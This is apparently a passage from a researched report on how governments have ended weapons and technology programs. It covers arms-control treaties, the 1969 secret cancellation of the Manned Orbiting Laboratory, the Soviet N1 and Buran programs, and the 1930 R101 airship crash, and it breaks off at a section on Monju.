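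The Pentagon's 2026 request included $25 billion for Golden Dome and $13.2 billion for the Missile Defense Agency, according to Military Times' *Missile Defense Agency's FY26 budget targets homeland missile defense* (2025). The two amounts may overlap. Congress provided roughly $25 billion for Golden Dome in a separate spending law in July 2025. In late 2026 the White House budget office was seeking another $5 billion.

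## When has a treaty ended a weapons or technology program?

Project Orion was an American plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions. Like Brilliant Pebbles, it could not have operated without breaking a treaty. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Orion ended 17 months later. Its developers had already been struggling for years to find a sponsor when the treaty was signed, so the treaty may not fully explain the cancellation.

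### How Orion would have worked

About once a second, the ship would have thrown out a small nuclear bomb and set it off behind itself. The explosion would have turned material packed around the bomb into a jet of hot gas, which would have hit a thick metal plate at the back of the ship. Shock absorbers between the plate and the crew would have softened each blow to a few times the force of gravity. In *Nuclear Pulse Propulsion (Orion) Technical Status Summary and Ground-Oriented Development Plan*, Day and Nance (1965) calculated that the gas would reach about 120,000°C at the plate. It would stay there for only a few hundred millionths of a second, too briefly to damage more than a thin surface layer.

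Orion's attraction was its fast exhaust. Freeman Dyson, a physicist on the project, explained why this mattered in *Death of a Project* (1965). Gas leaves a chemical rocket at about 4 kilometers per second at most, and a rocket heated by a nuclear reactor at about 8. A ship's starting weight roughly triples each time its mission needs a further change of speed equal to the exhaust speed. For a total change of 16 kilometers per second, a chemical rocket would have to start out about 80 times heavier than it finished (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), and a reactor-heated rocket about nine times heavier. The Orion engine designed in 1964 had an exhaust speed of roughly 18 to 25 kilometers per second, so a ship using it would start out less than three times heavier than it finished.

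*Nuclear Pulse Propulsion* (Schmidt, Bonometti and Morton, 2000) reports that that design could have taken eight astronauts and about 100 tonnes of equipment and supplies to Mars and back in 125 days. An estimate at the time put its development cost at $1.5 billion. The project spent only $10 million to $11 million in seven years and never built a ship, but its engineers flew a small model on chemical explosives to a height of between 60 and 100 meters, depending on the account.

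### Seven years without a secure sponsor

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began paying for Orion in 1958, the year the government created NASA. NASA did not want the project. In February 1960 one of its senior officials wrote that Orion's technical problems were so great that it "would not successfully compete for support". ARPA dropped the project, and the Air Force took it over.

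The Air Force could legally pay only for military projects, so Orion's staff had to think of military uses for a ship they wanted to take to Mars. Theodore Taylor, who led the project, recalled in Make's *Project Orion* that he "got carried away on crazy doomsday machines", including one that would blast lunar rocks at the Soviet Union. Officers proposed keeping about 20 nuclear-armed ships in deep space.

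The Space Review's *Starfleet was closer than you think*, which draws on declassified Air Force papers, reports that in 1962 the service's chief of staff, Curtis LeMay, wanted $1.36 billion over five years for Orion and an orbital base. That was 18% of the Air Force's planned spending on space development. Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert approved the plan but did not ask the Pentagon for the money, because he knew Defense Secretary Robert McNamara would not support it. In November 1962 Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, wrote that it was "still far from clear" that a substantial investment was justified. The article calls this a terrible mistake, but the papers show that the Pentagon had refused to expand Orion nine months before the test ban.

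In 1963 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was developing the Saturn Moon rocket, paid for a small study of missions for Orion. The next year the Air Force said it would continue only if NASA made a serious contribution. NASA was already struggling to pay for Apollo and refused in December 1964, so the Air Force stopped. An Air Force officer who still believed in the project told a conference that there was no approved program to continue it (Nance, Burke and Woodcock, 1965, *Orion Space Propulsion (Technical Status and Mission Potential)*).

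### Was Dyson right about who killed Orion?

Dyson blamed the Defense Department, the heads of NASA, the promoters of the test ban, and scientists in general. He thought they all had good motives, but he did not say which group mattered most.

The Defense Department and NASA probably ended Project Orion. McNamara's refusal to back it kept it a paper study, and NASA's refusal ended it. Dyson thought NASA's leaders feared a public disaster, since any official who considered Orion would imagine a shipload of bombs "wiping out half of Florida". Schmidt and his colleagues, all NASA engineers, add that no planned mission needed such a powerful ship and that NASA was already developing a reactor-heated rocket. Apollo could reach the Moon with chemical rockets.

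Scientists deserve the least blame for Orion's cancellation. Dyson complained that they did nothing to save it, but most had never heard of the project and so could not have defended it. The government kept the basic technical facts secret until October 1964, two months before NASA's final decision.

Dyson himself helped promote the test ban. He spent the summers of 1962 and 1963 at the government's disarmament agency, where he noticed that the number of nuclear tests was doubling about every three years. In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *The nuclear test ban and the end of Project Orion*, he said that supporting the ban "meant saying goodbye to Orion". He told Retro Report that he also testified for the treaty in the Senate. In his 1965 article, he mentioned none of this and claimed that the treaty's supporters shared "a total unconcern" for the project.

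Dyson had doubts about Orion before then. In *Project Orion*, a review of a book by Dyson's son, Kantrowitz (2002) says that Dyson lost his enthusiasm in 1959, when he calculated that fallout from each mission might cause about one additional case of cancer.

The treaty did not immediately stop work on Orion. According to DocsTeach's *Test Ban Treaty*, it banned nuclear weapon tests "or any other nuclear explosion" in space, which included peaceful explosions. But it allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. Day and Nance planned to develop the engine with chemical explosives and underground nuclear tests, leaving nuclear tests in space until the final phase. Work could therefore have continued legally for years, although the treaty would have prohibited the finished ship from flying.

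Schmidt and colleagues think the treaty's members might have granted an exemption for a peaceful spacecraft. Any member can propose an amendment, but all three original members have to approve it (Centre for International Law, *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, 1963). The Soviet Union, one of the three, could have vetoed the change, and no American agency was likely to spend $1.5 billion on a ship that needed Soviet permission to fly.

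Orion most likely ended because no agency that could fund it had a mission for it. The treaty gave NASA another reason not to fund it, and has probably done more to prevent a revival than it did to end the project. Orion was also easy to stop because it had no production contracts for legislators to defend and, in its early years, had about 40 staff at one company in San Diego.

### Do governments only sign away what they no longer want?

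Skeptics of arms control argue that a treaty only records a government's earlier decision to do without a weapon. Orion largely fits this view, because the Pentagon had turned it down before the test ban. The Safeguard missile-defense system is harder to explain this way, because the government had started to build it.

Safeguard used nuclear-armed interceptors to protect American missile silos. President Nixon proposed it in 1969 with up to 12 sites, and that August a Senate amendment to block it failed on a tied vote. His officials later defended it partly as something to trade in talks with the Soviet Union. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two sites, with 100 interceptors at each site. Two years later they reduced the limit to one site each.

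Because of the treaty, the Army abandoned a site it had started building in Montana, but it finished one in North Dakota, which the treaty allowed. That site became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The next day the House voted to close it, and the Army shut it down early in 1976. By then the Soviet Union was putting several warheads on each missile, so it could easily overwhelm the site's 100 interceptors. The program had cost about $6 billion.

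Congress ended Safeguard, though the ABM Treaty had helped by keeping the system too small to be worth running. Support for Safeguard was weak by 1972, but Nixon was still building it and gave up most of it in exchange for limits on Soviet missile defenses. The Soviet Union kept its one permitted site, around Moscow, and Russia still operates a successor to it.

### The INF Treaty destroyed new missiles

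The objection is weakest for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying a new missile, the SS-20, that could reach all of Western Europe. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, NATO responded in 1979 by agreeing both to accept new American missiles in Europe and to support talks on limiting such weapons.

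The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, including those in storage and those with conventional warheads. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, the last destroyed in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*.

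Many of these weapons were modern. The United States had deployed its first Pershing II missiles in West Germany only in late 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the SS-23 despite objections from Soviet generals, who particularly resented losing it. They said its range was only 400 kilometers, so the treaty should not have covered it.

The skeptics have a better case on the American side. In 1981, before the United States had deployed any of its planned missiles, President Reagan offered to cancel them if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Both countries also kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not cover, so they could still hit many of the same targets.

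The treaty also affected countries that had not signed it. In 1987 the Soviet Union demanded that the treaty include the American warheads on West Germany's Pershing IA missiles, and the United States replied that the talks covered only American and Soviet missiles, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. West Germany then agreed to destroy the missiles itself. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* reports that several European countries scrapped their own shorter-range missiles between 1991 and 2002. These were national decisions, and INF inspectors did not check the results.

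### Chemical weapons: an old decision and a long cleanup

Before the United States joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, it had already decided to destroy most of its own. Congress ordered the destruction of the older stockpile in 1985, while paying for a new generation of shells and bombs that kept two less dangerous chemicals apart until firing. In 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev agreed that their countries would stop production and keep no more than 5,000 tons each. In 1991 Bush promised to destroy all US chemical weapons once a global ban took effect.

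That ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention, came into force in 1997. It committed the United States to destroying all of its chemical weapons rather than some of them, and made this an obligation to other countries. The obligation mattered because destruction took far longer than planned, and a government acting alone might have been tempted to store the last weapons indefinitely. Communities near the depots fought the use of incinerators, costs rose to about $40 billion, and the country finished 11 years after its final deadline of 2012.

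Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stockpile in the world, and finished destroying it in 2017 with money from the United States and other countries. When the United States finished in July 2023, no declared stockpile remained anywhere. The skeptics are right that both large powers had lost interest in using these weapons, but the Chemical Weapons Convention required them to destroy their stockpiles, which totaled about 70,000 tonnes.

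Syria is a clearer example of a government giving up weapons it wanted. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators found that its air force carried out more chemical attacks afterward. The treaty and the threat led Syria to give up most of its stockpile but did not end the program.

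### Biological weapons: one program ended early, the other grew

A treaty did not end the American biological weapons program. Nixon renounced these weapons on 25 November 1969, more than two years before countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that an American program would encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The military had destroyed its stockpile by 1973, before the convention took effect in 1975.

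In 1971 Nixon also announced that part of the program's main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, would become a cancer research center. This gave some of the laboratory's scientists and people in the surrounding area less reason to resist the program's end.

The Soviet Union signed the same convention but expanded its biological weapons program. In the early 1970s it created a nominally civilian organization, Biopreparat, to hide a new weapons effort that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The work continued until at least the end of the 1980s, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

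The Soviet program is evidence against the objection, but it is not evidence that the treaty worked. The Soviet government agreed to give up a weapon it still wanted because it expected to get away with keeping it.

### What inspection added

The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. When anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, American officials suspected that it came from a weapons plant. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and foreign governments could not check.

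The ABM Treaty also had no inspectors, but this caused less trouble because satellites could detect the large radars and launch sites that a missile defense needed.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent inspectors to count the other's missiles, watch their destruction and confirm that bases had closed. Inspectors could also return at short notice, and each country kept a permanent watch outside one of the other's factories. American inspectors checked what left the plant at Votkinsk because it made a permitted long-range missile that looked similar to part of the banned SS-20. Counting was practical because missiles are large and come from few factories. An agreement between states on AI might lack that advantage.

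Inspection works best on what a government has declared. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors watched countries destroy their stockpiles, and they still visit commercial chemical plants. Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent Russia had never declared. Russia denied the accusation.

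Inspections can also end too early. INF inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) announced, although the ban had no end date. The United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014, over a land-based cruise missile. Inspectors might have missed the missile anyway, because they could visit only agreed sites, but without inspections the two governments were left arguing over secret intelligence.

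### How easily can governments undo these endings?

Each of these treaties lets a member leave at short notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger.

| Treaty | Notice required | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Three months | In force |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Three months | In force |
| ABM, 1972 | Six months | Ended June 2002 |
| INF, 1987 | Six months | Ended August 2019 |
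| Chemical weapons, 1993 | 90 days | In force |
| New START, 2010 | Three months | Expired February 2026 |

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left six months later. Within days, workers began preparing a site in Alaska for new interceptors. The interceptors came from research that the treaty had allowed to continue, and were not a revival of Safeguard, which had been closed for 26 years.

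The INF ban was even quicker to undo. The United States left on 2 August 2019, citing the Russian cruise missile, and 16 days later it tested a land-based cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned. It could do this so soon because it used a Tomahawk, which the Navy had kept at sea while the treaty was in force. In August 2025 Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by its promise not to deploy such missiles first. The countries had destroyed the missiles covered by the treaty but kept the knowledge and industry needed to build more.

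Chemical weapons would take longer to bring back in the United States, because the government has demolished its production plants and shown little interest in replacing them. A treaty seems to last longest when the weapon is of little use and nobody makes a close substitute. This supports part of the skeptics' argument, since lack of demand helps keep a program closed even when a treaty was a major reason it closed.

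New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed 18 inspections a year, but it did not end any program. When it expired on 5 February 2026, no treaty capped either country's strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the limits informally.

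Inspections had already stopped in March 2020, when the two governments suspended them because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that the Trump administration considers further arms control impossible without China, whose arsenal is growing quickly.

A week after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cited reports that the two sides would keep talking, but said both seemed ready to deploy more weapons. They could do so without starting a new program, because many of their existing missiles can carry extra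 warheads.

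## How do programs end when the decision is made in secret?

Governments have ended large programs without warning the public or the people working on them. A few officials stopped the American Manned Orbiting Laboratory and the Soviet N1 Moon rocket after private meetings. The Soviet space shuttle Buran ended more slowly, as a collapsing state ran out of money for it. No legislature held an open vote on ending any of these programs.

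### A spy station with a cover story

In August 1965 President Johnson announced that the Defense Department would build a Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL) to learn what people could do in space. He did not mention its main purpose, which was to have two astronauts spend about a month in orbit photographing Soviet weapons with a very powerful camera. The public knew the astronauts' names and what the rocket looked like, but the government kept the details of the spying mission, code-named DORIAN, secret until 2015. Most of the details below come from an internal history by Carl Berger, which Outzen published with the declassified records in *The DORIAN Files Revealed* (2015).

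MOL had two secret, uncrewed rivals. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, was already flying GAMBIT-3, which its managers expected to show details less than a foot across. The CIA also wanted a new satellite called HEXAGON, which would search much larger areas.

Supporters of MOL said its sharper photographs would let analysts judge the performance of Soviet weapons several times more accurately and two to three years sooner. In December 1968 CIA director Richard Helms replied that the photographs would be useful but not important enough "to justify the estimated cost". Robert Mayo, President Nixon's budget director, took up this argument in 1969. He calculated that each MOL mission would cost about $150 million, compared with $23 million for a GAMBIT-3 mission.

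| Date in 1969 | Decision | Money for fiscal year 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| January | Johnson's last budget | $576 million |
| 6 March | The Pentagon drops the uncrewed flights | $556 million |
| 2 April | Defense Secretary Melvin Laird stretches out the schedule, delaying the first launch by two to three months | $525 million |
| 9 April | Nixon cuts MOL again and cancels HEXAGON | $360 million |
| June | Nixon cancels MOL and keeps HEXAGON | $125 million to close MOL, and $175 million in the secret budget for its camera |

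The April cut would have saved $165 million in one year, but the Air Force calculated that it would delay the first crewed flight by up to a year and add at least $360 million to the total cost. Air Force Secretary Robert Seamans had already told the Pentagon's leaders to fund MOL properly or end it. His staff put the same choice in a draft memorandum to Nixon, dated 28 April and now among the records in the National Reconnaissance Office's *Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL)* (1969). The Air Force, MOL's own sponsor, therefore offered Nixon a way to cancel it. If he would not pay for steady progress, his advisers in the Air Force wrote, he should end the public program and keep only the secret camera for a possible uncrewed satellite.

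According to The Space Review, Helms asked Nixon to save HEXAGON, arguing that it was vital and MOL was not. On 21 April Mayo proposed keeping HEXAGON and cancelling MOL, which would save about as much. He also thought HEXAGON would reassure members of Congress who doubted that the United States could check Soviet compliance with an arms agreement.

### The meeting with Nixon

On 17 May Laird and Seamans went to the White House to defend MOL. Nixon, Mayo, national security adviser Henry Kissinger and James Schlesinger were there, along with Major General James Stewart, the program's vice director. Stewart's notes survive in the Department of the Air Force's *Meeting with the President re MOL* (1969).

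Seamans told Nixon that MOL had spent about $1.3 billion and needed another $1.9 billion. The program employed perhaps 65,000 people, including those at small suppliers. He said astronauts could photograph 20–25% more cloud-free targets a day, and that MOL offered the best chance of getting such photographs during Nixon's presidency. An uncrewed version would cost $1.2–1.4 billion to finish but would have serious limitations.

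Seamans also offered to find $350 million elsewhere in the Air Force budget. Berger gives $250 million, but General Stewart wrote his notes two days after the meeting, so his figure is probably more reliable. When Nixon asked for his opinion, Stewart said that an arms agreement with the Soviet Union would make the president want MOL sooner. As they left, Seamans reminded Nixon that spending would peak in fiscal year 1971. Nixon said he understood, but that 1970 was his immediate concern.

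Finishing MOL would cost another $1.9 billion and closing it about $125 million, so finishing made sense only if it would be worth the difference of about $1.8 billion. GAMBIT-3 was already photographing many of the same targets, so the extra detail in MOL's photographs alone had to be worth that much. Mayo did not think it was, and Nixon agreed with him.

### How the contractors and crew found out

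Berger could not establish when Nixon decided to cancel MOL. The Pentagon's research director told Stewart about the decision on 5 June. The next day, Stewart told the head of the MOL Systems Office, which managed the contractors, and then instructed him to keep the news from his staff until they finished work on Monday 9 June.

Officials planned to announce the decision inside the government first, then tell Johnson and former defense officials, then the members of Congress most affected. Contractors would receive their orders on the morning of 10 June, shortly before the press heard the news. Berger writes that the news was "a distinct shock" to people close to the program, including the astronauts.

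By the end of September, the four main contractor groups had cut their MOL workforce from 12,966 to 897. Susan Kasparian, a California high school student whose father had lost his job, wrote to the defense secretary to ask why. An officer in the program office drafted a reply about the need to reduce federal spending.

MOL's contractors first asked for $137 million in closing costs. The Air Force refused to pay their full fees and expected to settle for about $125 million. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Declassified Records* put the program's total cost at $1.56 billion over five and a half years, during which it never carried a crew into space.

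After MOL was cancelled, NASA received a simulator and computer that had cost about $30 million, and eight of the program's astronauts moved there. One of them, Robert Crippen, flew on the first Space Shuttle mission in 1981. The camera contract passed to the Air Force's secret satellite office in September 1969, but no uncrewed satellite ever carried the complete MOL system.

### What the cover story cost MOL

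The public knew that MOL existed and could criticize it, but the Air Force could not respond with its best argument for the program without revealing MOL's real mission, which was secret. In early 1969 Robert Benson, a former Pentagon employee, wrote in The Washington Monthly that MOL copied NASA's work and should "rank dead last" among national priorities. He thought the Air Force wanted it for the glamour.

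Representative Durward Hall, who knew about the camera, urged Stewart to release more information for this reason. But not everyone who heard the truth was convinced. When John Blandford, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, learned in a briefing that the cost would reach $3 billion, he said the United States "could buy the Kremlin" for that amount. He also said he could not support MOL if its only purpose was reconnaissance.

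Few members of Congress objected when MOL ended. Senator Howard Cannon of Nevada complained that the government was wasting the $1.3 billion it had spent. Congress had not yet passed the 1970 defense budget, so it could have tried to restore MOL's funding, as it did for the V-22 twenty years later. The V-22's supporters could openly explain why the Marines needed it, but MOL's supporters had to defend a space laboratory that seemed to duplicate NASA's.

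The cover story probably made MOL easier to cancel, but budget pressure and the program's narrow purpose mattered more. The Vietnam War was using up the defense budget, and Senate leaders wanted to cut at least $5 billion more from military spending. MOL also depended on a single mission that uncrewed satellites could mostly perform. An Air Force general had warned of this in 1964, but the service never found another mission that the Pentagon would accept.

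Some of the program's staff later thought MOL might have survived if the Air Force had flown a crew early, without the camera. That would have given the public something to see, but it would also have made MOL look even more like NASA's work, so it is hard to say whether flying early would have helped.

### The N1 after Korolev

In a secret decree of 3 August 1964, the Soviet government committed itself to landing a cosmonaut on the Moon, according to the space historian Siddiqi (2004). The mission's rocket, the N1, had 30 engines on its first stage. Its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, died in January 1966, and his deputy Vasily Mishin took over.

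All four N1 launches failed, in February and July 1969, June 1971 and November 1972. The second rocket fell back onto its launch pad less than three weeks before American astronauts landed on the Moon. Engineers had never fired the complete first stage on the ground, so they discovered some of its problems only in flight.

Korolev's death left the N1 without its most persuasive defender, but the program continued for eight more years, almost five of them after the Americans had won the race. The Soviet government had never admitted it was in the race, so it did not have to explain the failures to voters or a legislature.

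In May 1974 Dmitry Ustinov, the Communist Party secretary in charge of the defense industry, called a small meeting to decide what to do about the Soviet Moon rocket. RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket* reports that he invited neither Mishin nor Nikolai Kuznetsov, who had designed the engines. The officials doubted that Kuznetsov could make 30 engines work reliably together. Mstislav Keldysh, the head of the Academy of Sciences, could offer no scientific program that needed such a large rocket.

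Yuri Mozzhorin, the director of a space research institute, was the only person to argue for continuing, pointing out that the next N1 had improved engines. He later told Boris Chertok, one of Mishin's deputies, that the minister responsible for rockets had spoken against the N1 at the meeting but telephoned the next morning to say Mozzhorin had been right. Chertok repeats the story in *Rockets and People* (2011), but it rests on Mozzhorin's memory many years later. If it is true, some officials supported the cancellation because they knew Ustinov wanted it.

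### Glushko stops the work

On 21 May 1974 the government replaced Mishin with Valentin Glushko, who had fallen out with Korolev over the N1's engines in the early 1960s. Korolev had wanted engines that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. Glushko thought he could not develop large ones in time and preferred other propellants, so Korolev turned to Kuznetsov. Glushko had always opposed the N1 and had good reason to abandon it when he replaced Mishin.

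On 5 June, Glushko ordered an end to development and manufacturing of the N1. Later that month he asked Boris Dorofeyev, who led the project, to write an order terminating it. Dorofeyev refused, so Glushko wrote and signed the order himself, without consulting the council of chief designers.

Chertok says the government at first made no decision to end the N1. To make one, officials would have had to explain the failure, write off about five billion rubles and perhaps punish someone. RussianSpaceWeb puts the spending at about four billion. Most histories date the formal end to 1976, when the government approved the Energia rocket and the Buran shuttle, almost two years after the N1 program had ended in practice.

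Many people wanted to save the N1, and the factory that built it had parts and materials for rockets up to number 14. But the rocket's supporters could appeal only to the officials who had already decided to cancel it. Officers at the launch site held an all-night meeting and wrote to the leadership of the next Communist Party congress, but their superiors told them to concentrate on the new program. Andronik Iosifyan, the head of a major supplier, sent his own protest to the Central Committee, and an acquaintance there asked him to come and collect the letter.

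In August Ustinov heard some of their arguments at a meeting with the chief designers. Glushko asked for 12 billion rubles for new rockets, a Moon base and flights to Mars. Vladimir Barmin, who designed launch pads, crossed out Glushko's plans on the blackboard and proposed improving the N1 instead. Boris Komissarov, a senior defense-industry official, said the world would laugh at an American president who asked Congress to write off $4 billion for one rocket and provide $12.5 billion for another, and complained that in the Soviet Union nobody was even threatened with a reprimand. In May Komissarov had supported ending the N1, but he now thought Glushko was replacing one gamble with another.

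Chertok believed that the N1 would have flown successfully after one or two more launches, citing 220 test firings of 76 improved engines. This is better evidence than the program had before its first flight, but it does not show that 30 engines would have worked together. In 2014 an American Antares rocket powered by two refurbished N1 engines exploded after launch. Those engines were about 40 years old, so the accident does not settle whether the N1 would have succeeded.

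Personal rivalry can more easily explain how the N1 ended than why it failed. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, writes that Russian accounts focused repeatedly on the quarrel between Korolev and Glushko, although poor management, technical limits and shortages had troubled the rocket from the beginning. Ustinov's support mattered more than Glushko's dislike, because without that support Glushko could not have kept his order in force.

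### What remained of the N1

By 1976 workers had dismantled two assembled N1 rockets, a full-size test model and components for as many as seven more. People at the launch site turned some of the pieces into sheds, gazebos and playground structures. Glushko reportedly also ordered the documents destroyed.

Some of Kuznetsov's improved engines survived in storage, and American and Russian rockets used them decades later. Engineers rebuilt the launch pads for Energia and Buran. Destroying the rockets made the N1 hard to revive but did not end Soviet work on very large rockets. According to the RussianSpaceWeb page on the N1, the rocket remained secret for almost two decades.

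### Buran's slow starvation

The Soviet government built Buran largely because it feared the American Space Shuttle. According to Chertok, young mathematicians calculated in the 1970s that the Shuttle could dip into the atmosphere over Moscow and drop a nuclear bomb. Keldysh took the warning to Ustinov, and it then reached Leonid Brezhnev. The decree approving Energia and Buran followed in February 1976. Buran took people and money from Glushko's Moon plans, as he had argued a shuttle would.

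Buran made its only space flight on 15 November 1988, circling the Earth twice without a crew and landing automatically. The flight was a technical success, but the military had few uses for the shuttle. Its two most powerful backers were Ustinov, who had died in 1984, and Glushko, who died two months after the flight.

The government began cutting Buran's funding in the following years. Managers repeatedly postponed the second flight, and engineers left as their pay lost value. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the launch site became the property of Kazakhstan, a different country from the program's factories, and Russia could no longer afford regular flights.

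Most accounts say that President Boris Yeltsin formally ended the Buran program in June 1993. By then it had already lost most of its money and staff, so there was little work left to stop. In practice, Buran had ended earlier, when the government stopped paying for further flights, although nobody announced a termination at the time. A slow end like this is harder to fight than an open decision because each postponement leaves supporters hoping that the money will return.

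Secrecy explains less about Buran's end than about the N1's. Soviet newspapers covered the 1988 flight, and from 1989 journalists and elected deputies could openly question the cost of space programs. More than a thousand organizations had worked on Buran, but even a powerful constituency could not have obtained money the state did not have. The orbiter that had flown remained at the launch site until 2002, when its hangar roof collapsed, killing eight workers and destroying the orbiter.

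### A secret program that lasted too long

Secrecy can also help a program survive, as it helped Future Imagery Architecture. Under this program, the National Reconnaissance Office planned to replace its spy satellites with a new generation of optical and radar satellites. In 1999 the agency chose Boeing over Lockheed Martin, which had far more experience with large optical satellites.

In 2003 a government task force led by Thomas Young, a retired aerospace executive, concluded that the program was underfunded, technically flawed and "not executable". The government restructured it and gave it more money instead of ending it. In September 2005 John Negroponte, the first director of national intelligence, stopped work on the optical satellites, a year after the first was due. The New York Times reported in 2007 that cost estimates had risen from about $5 billion to as much as $18 billion.

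Negroponte had held his new post for only five months and had not started the program, so he had less reason to defend it. He ended only part of the program. Lockheed Martin took over the optical work, and Boeing kept building the radar satellites, the first of which flew in 2010. The government still needed the photographs, and unlike in 1969, it had no better substitute ready.

The Future Imagery Architecture program suggests that secrecy weakens outside checks more than it removes a program's defenders. The government received an independent warning, but most members of Congress and the public could not follow the details or ask why the work continued. The public also did not learn about the problems with the Navy's A-12 until shortly before that program ended. Secret programs can escape the Nunn-McCurdy rule on cost growth.

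A secret program can also have defenders among the members of Congress who know its details. In December 2004 Senator Jay Rockefeller said that the Senate Intelligence Committee had tried for two years to end a classified program, but other committees had kept funding it. Because the program was secret, its opponents could not tell voters what they were objecting to. Newspapers identified it as a stealth satellite, and Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, reportedly cancelled it in 2007.

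Secrecy makes a program's survival depend on fewer people. They can end it quickly, as Ustinov did with the N1, but they can also continue it despite poor results, as the Soviet government did when it expanded its secret biological weapons program for years. A change of leadership matters especially in secret programs because it can replace the few people whose support is needed. Negroponte and Nixon both ended work they had inherited.

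The known cases may make secret programs look easier to stop than they are, because governments are more willing to release records about programs that ended long ago than about ones that continue. Some secret programs may also have ended without outsiders learning they existed, so nobody can calculate how often secrecy leads to cancellation.

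## When does an accident end a state-backed technology?

The Soviet government continued the N1 rocket program for 18 months after the last of its four launch failures, all of which it hid from the public. Governments have less freedom to continue a program after a public accident, which is why the list of conditions that may make a cancellation possible includes an outside shock. But their responses to public accidents have varied widely. Britain gave up airships within a year of losing one, while NASA kept preparing for a Moon landing after a fire killed three astronauts.

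| Accident | Deaths or damage | Decision, and time since the accident | Opposition beforehand | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R101 airship, 1930 | 48 of 54 people on board | Britain abandoned airships after 10 months | Doubts about cost, no organized campaign | Ships and airplanes |
| Monju breeder, 1995 | Sodium fire, no injuries | Japan closed it after 21 years | Residents had been suing since 1985 | Ordinary reactors |
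| Fukushima, 2011, as seen from Germany | None in Germany | Parliament voted to close all reactors after 16 weeks | Very strong, with an earlier phase-out law | Coal, gas, wind and solar |
| Chernobyl, 1986, and Fukushima, as seen from France | Some fallout in 1986 | France kept its reactors | Weak in the main parties | Few domestic fuels |
| Apollo fire, 1967 | 3 astronauts | NASA continued and flew a crew after 21 months | Some criticism of the cost | None |
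| Challenger, 1986 | 7 astronauts | Reagan ordered a replacement after 6 months | Some criticism of the cost | Rockets for satellites, nothing American for crews |
| Columbia, 2003 | 7 astronauts | Bush announced the Shuttle's retirement after 11 months | Growing doubts about its age | Russian capsules, and a planned American one |

### The R101 and the end of British airships

In 1924 Britain's first Labour government began the Imperial Airship Scheme to connect Britain with India, Canada and Australia. A state factory at Cardington, north of London, built the R101. A private company used government money to build a second ship, the R100, which flew to Canada and back in the summer of 1930. The R101 left for India on 4 October 1930 and crashed in northern France early the next morning. The crash killed several of the ship's designers and the program's sponsor, Lord Thomson, who had started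 it as air minister.

In May 1930 a junior minister told Parliament that the government would decide whether to build more airships only after further trial flights (Hansard, 1930). Engineers had started designing a larger ship, the R102, because the first two could not carry enough to cover their costs on the planned routes.

After the crash, ministers waited for an inquiry, whose report reached them just before Easter (Hansard, 1931). One member of Parliament soon complained about the "very high cost" of the airship bases (Hansard). By 6 May the government was also waiting for a committee that was looking for spending cuts during the Depression (Hansard).

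On 14 May 1931 Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald announced that Britain would build no more airships for the time being, but would keep a small staff at Cardington and use the R100 for experiments. The Spectator (1931) reported that Sir Samuel Hoare, a former air minister, and Sir John Simon, who had led the inquiry, both approved. In August, during a financial crisis, the cabinet gave up the experiments too, and the government sold the R100 for scrap.

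The R100 had never crashed, so safety alone does not explain why the government scrapped it. The R101 crash killed the airship scheme's main defender and halted the scheme for seven months, and the Depression then led the government to cancel it. The scheme was also easier to cancel because Imperial Airways had opened an airplane route to India in 1929.

### Monju's 21 years

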